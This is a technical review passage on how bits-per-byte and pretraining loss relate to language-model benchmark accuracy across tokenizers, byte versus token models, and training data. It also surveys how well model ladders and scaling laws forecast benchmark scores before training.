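| MBPP | short Python programs | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval | Python functions | −0.28 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | −0.30 | 0.66 |

Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores, and the 95% confidence intervals for BLiMP and MBPP include zero. The correlations would be close to −1 if lower BPB reliably meant a better model.

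Training noise partly explains why this experiment found only weak correlations. The models are small, and changing the tokenizer moves their BPB and their scores only a little, so random variation between training runs can hide a real relationship. Scores varied between tokenizers by only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as they varied when Meister trained the same configuration twice. The last column of the table gives the limit that this noise places on each correlation. Dividing each correlation by its limit roughly estimates what it would be without noise. The corrected correlations are still only moderate, at about −0.43 for MBPP, −0.36 for HumanEval and −0.45 for GSM8K.

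The small size of the models is a more serious problem for the three tests of coding and mathematics, GSM8K, MBPP and HumanEval. Meister trained a separate set of models on mathematics and code because models of this size did not develop these abilities when trained mostly on ordinary language. The 85-tokenizer models appear, from their training data, to belong to the ordinary-language set. Their scores on these tests may therefore be weak evidence of how BPB relates to skill in models that can do such tasks.

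The BLiMP result is harder to attribute to weak models or noisy scores. These models can do the task, with typical accuracies a little over 80%, and BLiMP has the least noisy scores of the four, yet its correlation with BPB is practically zero. BLiMP depends on the difference between the probabilities of two sentences, while BPB measures only one of them. A tokenizer that lets the model encode both sentences in fewer bits lowers BPB without changing which sentence is more probable.

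Because these results cover only a narrow range of BPB, they don't show that BPB would fail to separate a weak model from a much stronger one. The results are still relevant to choosing between tokenizers, because the differences in BPB are usually about this small.

Schaeffer and Koyejo found a correlation of −0.65 between GSM8K scores and BPB on a held-out sample of the training mixture, but this correlation is difficult to interpret. Across the same tokenizers, GSM8K scores had a rank correlation of only −0.22 with BPB on GSM8K's own problems and solutions, so the stronger correlation must come from something other than how well the models predict GSM8K text. Held-out BPB was also little help in choosing between tokenizers with similar scores. Among pairs whose GSM8K scores differed by less than the typical variation between runs, the tokenizer with the lower BPB scored higher in 61% of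 cases.

### Which part of the cost changes?

On multiple-choice benchmarks, one can calculate the format and decision terms exactly. Schaeffer and Koyejo did this for 49 models, 33 from Meister's collection and 16 from TokSuite, a set of models with about a billion parameters each and different tokenizers. The table shows how much the decision term typically changed for each change of 1 in answer BPB when they scored the text of the answers.

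| Benchmark | TokSuite, 14 tokenizers | TokEval, 24 tokenizers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The rest of each change was in the format term. On ARC-Easy, for example, a tokenizer that lowered answer BPB by 0.10 typically lowered the decision term by only 0.003 or 0.004. The other 0.096 or so came from making the offered answers more likely as a group, which does not affect accuracy.

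Accuracy should then follow the decision term more closely than total BPB, and it does on two of the three benchmarks with published figures. Across the 24 TokEval tokenizers, ARC-Easy accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.89 with the decision term and −0.37 with answer BPB. On HellaSwag the correlations were −0.94 and −0.81. On MMLU the two were about equally weak (−0.43 and −0.47).

BPB did best on the HellaSwag benchmark, partly because people wrote the correct endings while an early language model wrote the wrong ones. A model that is better at predicting human prose therefore gains more on the correct endings than on the wrong ones, even if it ignores the passage. When Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the passages, the models still chose correctly 31% of the time, compared with 36% with the passages and 25% by chance.

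They also repeated the measurement with the letters A to D in place of the full answers. Most of the change was again in the format term, but every model was at chance on the letters. The decision term barely moves when a model cannot do the task at all, so this half of the evidence is weak for the same reason as the coding results.

Meister's analysis is consistent with BPB and task scores depending on different features of a tokenizer. It compared 14 tokenizer properties with the performance of models trained with those tokenizers. How evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary was the best predictor of BPB on translated sentences in the training languages (rank correlation −0.80), but it did not significantly predict any of the task scores. For MBPP, the only significant predictor was how often token boundaries line up with the units of a programming language, such as names and operators (0.61).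 That property was barely correlated with BPB on code (0.16). Meister attributes its link with MBPP to how the tokenizers handle line breaks. The exact figures are uncertain because the analysis tested many properties on few tokenizers.

### Reading bytes instead of tokens

Except for one byte-level tokenizer in TokSuite, the tokenizers in these experiments produce tokens that average several bytes. Marathe and colleagues studied a much larger change, from tokens to single bytes. Their models all have 1.28 billion parameters in their layers, and the token models have another 0.53 billion for their vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. All the models were trained on up to a trillion bytes of the same mixture of text.

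They fitted the BPB of each kind of model on held-out text as a function of the training compute C, in operations:

BPB of token models = 1.075 × 10^9 × C^−0.500 + 0.957

BPB of byte models = 4.467 × 10^6 × C^−0.366 + 0.897

The last number in each formula is the BPB that the model would approach with unlimited training. The token models have a lower BPB at first but level off sooner. Setting the two formulas equal shows that the curves cross at about 9.6 × 10^20 operations, where both kinds of model have a BPB of 0.99.

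Marathe and colleagues also fitted average accuracy on six benchmarks as a function of BPB, separately for each kind of model. Combining the two sets of formulas gives the following estimates:

| Training compute, in operations | BPB, tokens | BPB, bytes | Accuracy, tokens | Accuracy, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 × 10^20 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 41% | 35% |
| 1.8 × 10^21 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 42% | 37% |
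| 3 × 10^22 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 45% | 45% |
| Unlimited | 0.96 | 0.90 | 46% | 51% |

When the BPB curves cross, the token model is still about six percentage points ahead in accuracy. At 1.8 × 10^21 operations, the byte model has the lower BPB but scores about five points lower. Marathe and colleagues trained models at that budget and observed the same reversal on nearly all of their benchmarks, so it is not just a product of the fitted curves. The accuracy curves cross only near 3 × 10^22 operations, where the byte model's BPB is about 0.04 lower.

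The lower rows of the table are less certain. The largest token model used about 1.8 × 10^21 operations and the largest byte model about 9 × 10^21, so the accuracy crossing lies beyond both. The estimated long-run BPB of the byte models also depends on the learning rate: it was 0.897, 0.908 and 0.912 for the three rates tested. The token curve has some outside support, since Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which trained on about 9 trillion tokens, scored 45.9% on the same benchmarks, compared with a long-run prediction of 46.0%. No comparable check exists for the byte curve.

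Marathe and colleagues also trained some models by distillation, in which a small model learns to match the probabilities of a larger one (here Llama 3 8B). They conclude that tokenization and training method both change the relationship between BPB and accuracy, but their formulas imply that tokenization matters far more. At a BPB of 0.98, the predicted accuracy is about 42% for both token models, distilled or not, and between 36% and 37% for all four kinds of byte model.

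A byte model may be less accurate than a token model at the same BPB because it has been trained on less text. It uses almost five times as much compute on each stretch of text. At the crossing point, it has been trained on about 110 billion bytes, compared with about 530 billion for the token model. It may reach the same BPB by getting better at local patterns such as spelling, which lower BPB but don't help to answer questions. Marathe and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that models learn different things when they use more compute on less text, but they did not test it by giving both kinds of model the same amount of text and compute.

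Measurement error is a less likely cause. Scoring only one tokenization makes the BPB of token models slightly too high, but typically by less than 0.5%, or 0.005 here, whereas the byte models needed a BPB about 0.04 lower to reach the same accuracy. Other differences between the training setups could account for some of the gap. For example, the byte models processed less text in each training step and needed an extra normalisation step to keep training stable.

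### Changing the training data

Researchers can also ask how a model's loss on ordinary text relates to its loss on benchmark answers. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, describe this relationship with a loss-to-loss law:

loss on text y = K × (loss on text x − E_x)^κ + E_y

E_x and E_y are the lowest losses the model could reach on the two texts, and the other two constants, K and κ, are fitted. A single model saved at many points during training traces out a curve. The researchers then changed one feature of the model or its training, retrained it from scratch, and checked whether the new points fell on the old curve. They used more than 6,000 saved models.

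Changing the training data shifted the curve a lot. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture made little difference, and changing model size, context length, learning rate and similar settings made almost none. The architectures included Llama, which uses attention over earlier text, and Mamba, which keeps a running summary of it.

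Some of their published losses show how large these effects are. All the models below have about 420 million parameters and had been trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and C4 is a general web collection.

| Model | Training data | Average loss on five general texts | Average loss on correct answers | Loss on MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
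| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| Mamba | the Pile | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| Llama | the Pile | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |

The two Mamba models, one trained on FineWeb-Edu and the other on C4, predict general text almost equally well, but their average losses on benchmark answers differ by 0.87. With the data fixed, switching from Mamba to Llama changes the loss on answers by at most 0.16. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest loss on general text but do much worse on the answers than those trained on FineWeb-Edu, probably because educational pages resemble exam questions more than the Pile's varied contents do.

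The effect of architecture is small but not always negligible. Mamba and Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu have the same loss on FineWeb-Edu text (2.90), yet Mamba's loss on ARC-Easy answers is 5.27 and Llama's is 5.73. Mamba also has the lower loss on these answers in a slightly smaller pair of models. With the other two training datasets, the gap is smaller and does not always favor Mamba, so Mamba has no general advantage here. One set of published models also fell well off the curve for its training data. Those models used the same parameters for reading and predicting tokens, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest is the cause, though they did not test this.

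Their results are compatible with the poor correlations across tokenizers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues looked at losses from early in training to the end, a range so wide that small differences between tokenizers look unimportant. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared fully trained models whose BPB differed little, where the same small differences can determine which tokenizer does better. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied the tokenizer much less than Marathe and colleagues did, using vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens and no byte models.

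A loss-to-loss law predicts a model's loss on the correct answer, including the format term, but it doesn't predict accuracy. Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, the harder version of ARC-Easy, although its loss on the correct answers fell as smoothly as the law predicted. Two models on the same curve may therefore have the same loss on an answer but differ in how likely they are to choose it.

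### Is loss enough when the data is fixed?

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) takes the more optimistic view that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they learned from the same data, which it calls the perplexity-capability correspondence. If it holds, researchers could compare model designs by loss alone and skip the noisy benchmarks.

Most of the support they cite comes from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, whose laws relate one loss to another, not loss to accuracy. For their own check, they compared two designs, one with layers that rescale the model's internal numbers before each main processing step and one with those layers after it. They trained several hundred models with the first design and over a thousand with the second, with 4 to 134 million parameters, and plotted accuracy against loss on a few tasks that such small models can do,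 including ARC-Easy. Models of both designs followed the same trend.

This is direct evidence about accuracy, but it covers only a modest change of architecture in very small models with a single tokenizer. Marathe and colleagues provide a counterexample to the broader claim, since their byte and token models learned from the same mixture of text and still differed by about six points at equal BPB. Training on the same data is therefore not enough to make equal BPB mean equal accuracy if the models divide the text in very different ways. Lourie and colleagues say that changing the data breaks the correspondence, and they recommend testing it on a few tasks before relying on it, which takes little compute compared with training the models.

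### Architecture and training method

Models with the same data, tokenizer and loss can still differ in what they have learned internally. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* with models that fill in missing words. They generated their training text from known rules or from another language model, so they knew the lowest loss that any model could reach, and they compared models that had almost reached it.

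In one test, researchers gave a model a second training objective designed to harm its later performance without raising its loss. The comparison also includes a "lookup table", a hypothetical model that gives exactly the right probabilities and represents each sentence internally by those probabilities alone.

| Model | Loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
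| Harmful second objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The tasks were to identify the hidden grammatical categories the generator had used to build each sentence. The lookup table had the lowest possible loss but the worst accuracy. Among normally trained models with nearly the same loss, larger ones scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher, depending on the dataset. Accuracy also kept rising when training continued after the loss stopped falling.

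Liu, Xie and colleagues explain these differences by the flatness of the solution, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Many parameter settings can give the same minimal loss. Training uses a small random batch of text at each step, and because text is never fully predictable, this randomness keeps changing the parameters even after the loss has reached its minimum. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, these changes gradually move the model towards flatter solutions. In their experiments, the flatter models were also more accurate. A large model can imitate any smaller one, so its flattest solution is at least as flat as the smaller model's, which may be why larger models did better.

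They also analyzed a toy language of matching brackets in which one bracket is missing. A model can fill the gap by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets, or by using a large collection of random features that happen to give the right answer. Both methods achieve the lowest possible loss, but counting is the flattest solution, and it also works on sequences where the brackets don't match.

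These results don't carry over directly to ordinary benchmarks. The researchers measured accuracy by training a small classifier on the model's internal representation of each sentence, or by training the whole model further. Two models that give every text the same probability must make the same choices on any benchmark that uses those probabilities, so hidden differences between them can only matter once someone trains them further or uses their internal representations. Real language models are also far from the lowest possible loss, where these effects were strongest, and Liu, Xie and colleagues say that reaching that loss on real data was not computationally feasible.

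Later experiments on ordinary text have mostly found smaller effects. Mayilvahanan and colleagues saw no shift in the loss-to-loss curve when they changed the learning rate, its schedule or the weight decay, which keeps parameters small. But they tested only common settings, and they excluded one of their two optimizers because most of its runs failed to converge. They also cite an exception from 2024, when Saunshi and colleagues found a markedly different relationship between perplexity and accuracy in a model that grew during training by adding layers copied from a smaller version of itself. Marathe and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues that found a mismatch between loss and benchmark performance when the optimizer changed. A model trained with an unusual method therefore needs its own benchmark results, even if its loss is similar to that of other models.

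### When equal BPB means equal ability

Equal BPB is good evidence of similar ability if two base models were trained on the same data by ordinary methods and use the same or very similar tokenizers. Differences in size or between common architectures then seem to matter little. As with released models, the text used to measure BPB should also resemble the task. Even then, equal BPB suggests only that average performance is similar, and scores on individual benchmarks may differ.

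Two models from different developers rarely meet these conditions, because their training data differs and is often secret. If their BPB is equal, they predict the test text equally well, but much uncertainty remains about what else they can do. Data from Marathe and colleagues, comparing bytes with tokens, suggest that a model can have a clearly better BPB and still be less accurate.

The mismatch may shrink as models improve. Schaeffer and Koyejo conjecture that BPB is a good proxy for ability only when a model is close to the true distribution of texts. A weaker model can lower its BPB a lot by learning the usual form and wording of answers, without getting better at choosing between them. Nobody has tested this conjecture with a controlled set of large models. Until someone does, researchers who compare tokenizers can report the decision term on multiple-choice questions alongside BPB.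 This term is also measured in bits and changes smoothly as a model improves, but it excludes the bits that come from predicting format and wording.

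## How well does loss forecast benchmark scores before a model is trained?

Developers want to know a large model's benchmark scores before paying to train it, and they usually forecast them in two steps. The first step predicts the model's loss from its size and training data, or from its compute, and the second converts that loss into a score. Both steps rely on curves fitted to much cheaper models. These forecasts have come within a point or two of the real score on some multiple-choice benchmarks but have missed by ten points or more on others.

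### Model ladders

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the method on two OLMo 2 models: a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. To forecast these models' benchmark scores, they trained a "ladder" of 16 small models with the same architecture and data mixture. The ladder has four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and each size was trained on four amounts of text, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Training all 16 took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two target models.

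The first step predicts answer BPB, the bits per byte on the correct answer given the question:

answer BPB = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five numbers, including the floor E, come from fitting the formula to the ladder models.

The second step turns answer BPB into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The curve is flat at both ends because a model with a very high loss is only guessing, and one with a very low loss can't do much better than 100%. To fit this curve, Bhagia and colleagues used about 1,400 saved versions of the ladder models from different points in training. For MMLU, the published fits amount to

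answer BPB = 38.07 / N^0.23 + 100.09 / D^0.24 + 0.45

accuracy = 0.26 + 0.74 / (1 + exp(4.83 × (answer BPB − 0.62)))

For the smaller target, the first formula gives 0.208 + 0.095 + 0.45, or about 0.753 BPB. The second converts this to an accuracy of 51.5%, but the model scored about 49%. Most of that gap comes from rounding in the published constants, since the unrounded formulas came within 0.6 points.

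The table shows the errors for all eight benchmarks, in percentage points. The last two columns use the ordinary loss on C4, the general web collection, instead of answer BPB.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer BPB, 7B | Answer BPB, 13B | C4 loss, 7B | C4 loss, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
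| Social IQa (social situations) | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

Averaged over the eight benchmarks, forecasts from answer BPB missed by about 4 points at both sizes, while those from C4 loss missed by 2.0 and 3.5. The advantage of C4 loss comes entirely from the two ARC benchmarks. Without them, answer BPB does better at both sizes, by a little for the 7B model and by about 2 points for the 13B. Bhagia and colleagues recommend answer BPB because it did best on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have the most questions and therefore the least noisy scores. But they chose it using the same two models on which they measured its errors, so those errors are probably somewhat lower than they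 would be on other models.

They also tested whether a benchmark is harder to forecast when the largest ladder model's answer BPB fluctuates more over its last ten saved versions. Across ten benchmarks, including two they had left out of the main test for being too noisy, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second step. The result depends heavily on one of the excluded benchmarks, Winogrande, which had both the largest fluctuation and by far the largest error. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.33. A noisy loss is a reason for caution, but a low level of noise doesn't guarantee a good forecast, since the loss fluctuated less on ARC-Challenge than on CommonsenseQA and the ARC-Challenge forecast was still much worse.

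Shrinking the ladder from 3.2% to 0.1% of the 7B model's compute raised the relative error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder improved the forecasts more than training the small ones for longer. The full ladder also gave usable forecasts for a 32-billion-parameter model that took about 220 times the ladder's compute. The forecasts were within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, though errors were larger overall.

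### How errors pass from one step to the next

An error in the predicted loss matters most where the S-shaped curve is steep. Take an invented benchmark with four options, on which

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.7 / (1 + exp(10 × (x − x0)))

where x is answer BPB and x0 is the midpoint of the curve. The slope at the midpoint is −0.7 × 10 / 4, or −1.75. A prediction that is wrong by 0.02 BPB therefore moves the forecast accuracy by 0.035, or 3.5 points. At 0.3 BPB above the midpoint, where the model is still close to guessing, the same error moves it by only 0.6 points.

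Real curves differ a lot in steepness. An error of 0.02 BPB at the midpoint would shift the forecast by 1.8 points on the fitted curve for MMLU and 4.7 points on the one for HellaSwag. For MMLU, 0.02 BPB is a little under 3% of the loss. In the ladder tests, errors in the first step ranged from 0.2% to 18.5% of the loss.

The second step adds its own error, which can add to the first step's error or partly cancel it. On ARC-Easy, the ladder overestimated the 7B model's answer BPB by 13.3%, which lowered the accuracy forecast. The second step would have underestimated accuracy by a relative 4.5% even with the true BPB, and together the two errors made the forecast 9.4% too low. On Social IQa, the second step was off by 4.7% when given the true BPB, but the complete forecast was off by only 2.0% because the errors partly cancelled. An accurate final forecast is therefore weak evidence that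 both steps are accurate, so anyone testing a forecast should check each step separately.

### GPT-4 and Llama 3

Two earlier forecasts extrapolated much further. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports a prediction of GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a scaling law with a loss floor to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and GPT-4's measured loss fell on the fitted curve.

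They also forecast results on HumanEval, the set of Python problems, using models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. This was not a two-step forecast, because it went straight from compute to the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that succeed:

average of −log(pass rate) = α / C^k

C is compute, and α and k are fitted. An average of logarithms differs from the usual benchmark score. If a model solves one problem on 90% of its attempts and another on 10%, its ordinary score is 50%, but the average logarithm corresponds to 30%. The formula also works only if every problem has a pass rate above zero, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It describes the forecasts for four other groups as almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on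 the easiest group. OpenAI registered these forecasts before training finished, so it could not have adjusted them to fit the result, but it published graphs instead of error figures.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step forecast of the flagship model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge. Meta first fitted a straight line relating compute to the log loss on the correct answer, using models trained with up to 10^22 operations. It then fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy. The 405-billion-parameter flagship used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 3,800 times as many as the largest model in the first step, yet the forecast was only slightly too low. The second step required less extrapolation because Meta also included its older Llama 2 models, some of which had used much more compute than the new small ones.

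ARC-Challenge is also the benchmark on which the ladder's forecasts were least accurate. Unlike Bhagia and colleagues' main method, Meta's predicted loss from compute alone, using the best model size for each budget. When Bhagia and colleagues used compute alone, their error in the 7B model's ARC-Challenge loss fell from 7.0% to 2.4%, but their error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to 4.3%. Meta's access to larger models for the second step may have helped too. Meta reported a forecast for only this benchmark, so its success doesn't show how well the method would have worked on the other seven.

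### What to refit when the data or the tokenizer changes

If the training data changes, the first step needs refitting. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same architecture on the same sources, mixed in different proportions. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, so a curve fitted to one mixture would have given wrong predictions for the other.

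The second step may also need refitting, depending on the loss it uses. Ge and colleagues found that public models with the same loss per character on benchmark text could score differently on MMLU and BBH. Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed that the relationship between general loss and loss on benchmark answers also shifts with the training data. Answer BPB avoids that shift because the first step predicts the loss on the answers directly. Meta's curve for ARC-Challenge worked even though it combined models with two data mixtures and two tokenizers. But those models ranged widely in ability, and a curve that fits such a range can still be several points off for any one recipe.

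The formula in the first step counts training data in tokens, so the old constant for D no longer means the same thing after the tokenizer changes. Counting the data in bytes corrects this. But the tokenizer also affects how fast a model learns from the text, and measuring that effect requires training new small models.

The second step is riskier, because a new tokenizer can lower answer BPB while barely changing how well the model chooses between answers, as Schaeffer and Koyejo found on ARC-Easy. If the same happened on the invented benchmark above, a tokenizer that lowered answer BPB by 0.02 would raise the forecast by 3.5 points but the real score by very little. The curve that converts BPB into accuracy can differ between tokenizers, even though BPB itself is comparable across them. Both steps need refitting for a switch from tokens to bytes, where Marathe and colleagues found a gap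 of about six points at equal BPB.

### How often the relationship holds

The ladder tests cover benchmarks on which scores improve fairly regularly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how typical that is in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Using results from models that Gadre and colleagues had trained in 2024 and tested on 46 tasks, they checked whether scores improved linearly with a transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) fit this pattern closely. On the others, scores got worse as loss fell, rose and then fell, were too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

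The 39% figure is the share of tasks that closely fit a linear law, so it does not measure how often two-step forecasts succeed. Lourie and colleagues counted tasks with a sudden S-shaped rise as failures because such curves are hard to extrapolate, whereas the ladder method assumes an S-shaped curve from the start. They also used loss on general text instead of answer BPB. Still, assuming an S-shaped curve does not help on tasks where scores fall or fluctuate as the loss improves.

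Some of the irregular tasks may be irregular only in one experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the models of Gadre and colleagues but improved cleanly in another group of models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the models of Gadre and colleagues covered a wide enough range of losses to reveal a trend that didn't appear in the other group's narrower range. The experiments differed in architecture, in how they worded the tasks and, for CommonsenseQA, in the number of answers to choose from, so a developer can't assume that a benchmark will behave predictably because it did so for someone else.

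The relationship between loss and benchmark score also depends on the text used to measure loss. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, another web-based collection, followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models scored much higher at the same loss. On CoQA, which tests answering questions in conversation, changing the text reversed which training data looked better.

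Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain part of this unreliability for multiple-choice questions. They scored individual questions with five model families and measured how closely each score followed training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. Rescaling the probabilities so that the offered answers added up to one reduced that share to 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

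Accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the correct one, and changes in those don't average out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect the result on a question where neither was close to being the most probable answer, but it can change the result where one was. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong answers tend to rise together with compute, but that for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

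Bhagia and colleagues also tried forecasting a loss that includes the wrong answers. Given its true value, this loss predicted accuracy with an average error of 2.75%, against 3.6% for answer BPB, which supports the view that the wrong answers matter. But the complete forecasts, which first predict the loss and then convert it to accuracy, got worse. They missed by about 5 points on average instead of 4, and by 9 to 10 points on MMLU, because the new loss varies too little. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%, so a tiny error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in the predicted accuracy.

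### Are sudden jumps artefacts of scoring?

Researchers have reported abilities that seem absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones. If this is common, no curve fitted to small models can be trusted. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier work, some of it their own, which found that many such jumps come from how researchers score and sample the answers.

Suppose a task takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with the same probability, and only a completely correct answer counts:

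| Success on each step | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten steps right | 0.1% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% | 90.4% |

The skill improves steadily along the top row, while the score hardly moves at first and then climbs fast. The logarithm of the score is ten times the logarithm of the success per step, so it changes smoothly throughout. This is one reason OpenAI chose to forecast the logarithm of the pass rate. Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% has an 82% chance of getting every one of 200 questions wrong, and it would then look the same as a model with no ability.

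In the two OLMo 2 models that Bhagia and colleagues used as targets, the relationship between loss and accuracy depended on the form of the question. When the evaluators compared the loss on the full text of each answer, accuracy rose smoothly as loss fell. When the model had to name the letter of the right answer instead, accuracy stayed near chance for a while, rose rapidly, and then rose slowly. The rapid phase came at the same point on every benchmark, after about 70,000 training steps for the 7B model and 20,000 for the 13B. The models are unlikely to have learned about science and social situations at the same moment, so the rapid improvement presumably came from learning how to answer with a letter.

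Both models had used about 1.2 to 1.3 × 10^22 operations by then, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Two models are too few to establish a threshold, but this figure explains why the jump couldn't be predicted from the ladder, whose largest model used only 2 × 10^21 operations. Bhagia and colleagues needed results from the first half of the 7B model's own training and the first quarter of the 13B model's to forecast accuracy on lettered questions. Their MMLU forecasts were then within 0.4 points, but much of the money for training had already been spent.

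Some jumps remain even with a smoother measure. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studied induction, the ability to continue a sequence by copying what followed the same words earlier in the text. It measured how much a model's loss falls when a random sequence is repeated. In small public models from the Pythia family, this drop grew from 0.022 nats after about 1 billion training tokens to 9.7 nats at the next saved version, after about 2 billion. The measure is a difference in log loss and has no pass mark, so the scoring can't have produced the jump. Average loss on ordinary text can still fall smoothly through such a change because it depends on many skills.

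Howe could forecast when induction would appear in a given run by watching for a component that forms earlier, rather than by using the loss. In 30 tiny models trained with identical settings, a component that attends to the previous token always formed before induction, typically 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but typically gave only 50 steps of warning. The component method requires knowing which component forms first. In an artificial language where the component was useful for another reason, it also formed in all ten models that could not develop induction, so predicting induction from its appearance alone gave a false alarm in each of them.

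Some jumps therefore come from the scoring method, and others are real. The first kind is easier to forecast because a smoother measure restores the trend. But the forecast must then be converted back to the score people care about, and a program that is 90% correct may still be useless.

### Forecasting accuracy without loss

If errors build up over two steps, one could skip the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fit accuracy directly to compute:

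−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The formula has only two constants, A and α, but it produces an S-shaped curve. For example, if α were 0.2 (an invented value) and Q started at 1%, successive tenfold increases in compute would raise Q to 5%, 16%, 31%, 48%, 63% and 75%.

The Apple researchers trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to runs with up to 6 × 10^21 operations, all with 20 training tokens per parameter, and tested it on larger runs, where the average error was 1.5 points. Two-step forecasts from the same experiments missed by 4.4 points with a straight line as the second step and 4.7 with an S-shaped curve. In a separate comparison covering all twelve benchmarks, the direct formula's average error was 2.0 points, and its largest was 5.6, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

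Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, reporting average errors above 30 points when they predicted accuracy in one step. The two results are compatible because the formulas are so different. Bhagia and colleagues' one-step formula had seven constants, which they fitted to only the 16 finished ladder models. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted formula did not depend on model size at all. Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants to data from dozens of compute budgets. Having few constants for the available data seems to matter more than the number of steps.

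The forecasts are even harder to compare because they extrapolate by different amounts. The middle column below shows the target model's compute divided by that of the largest single model used in the fit.

| Forecast | Times more compute | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues, direct | up to 6.7 | 1.5 points on average |
| Krajewski and colleagues, two-step | up to 6.7 | 4.4 to 4.7 points on average |
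| Bhagia and colleagues, 7B | 83 | 3.8 points on average |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 13B | about 200 | 4.2 points on average |
| OpenAI, HumanEval | at least 1,000 | small, no figure published |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, ARC-Challenge | 3,800 (first step) | slightly too low |

The ladder's two-step forecasts were a little more accurate than Apple's while extrapolating at least twelve times further. The advantage of direct prediction is therefore unproven at the distances where a forecast saves the most money. The comparison doesn't prove that Apple's two-step baseline was weak, because the benchmarks differ and Apple's include written mathematics and code.

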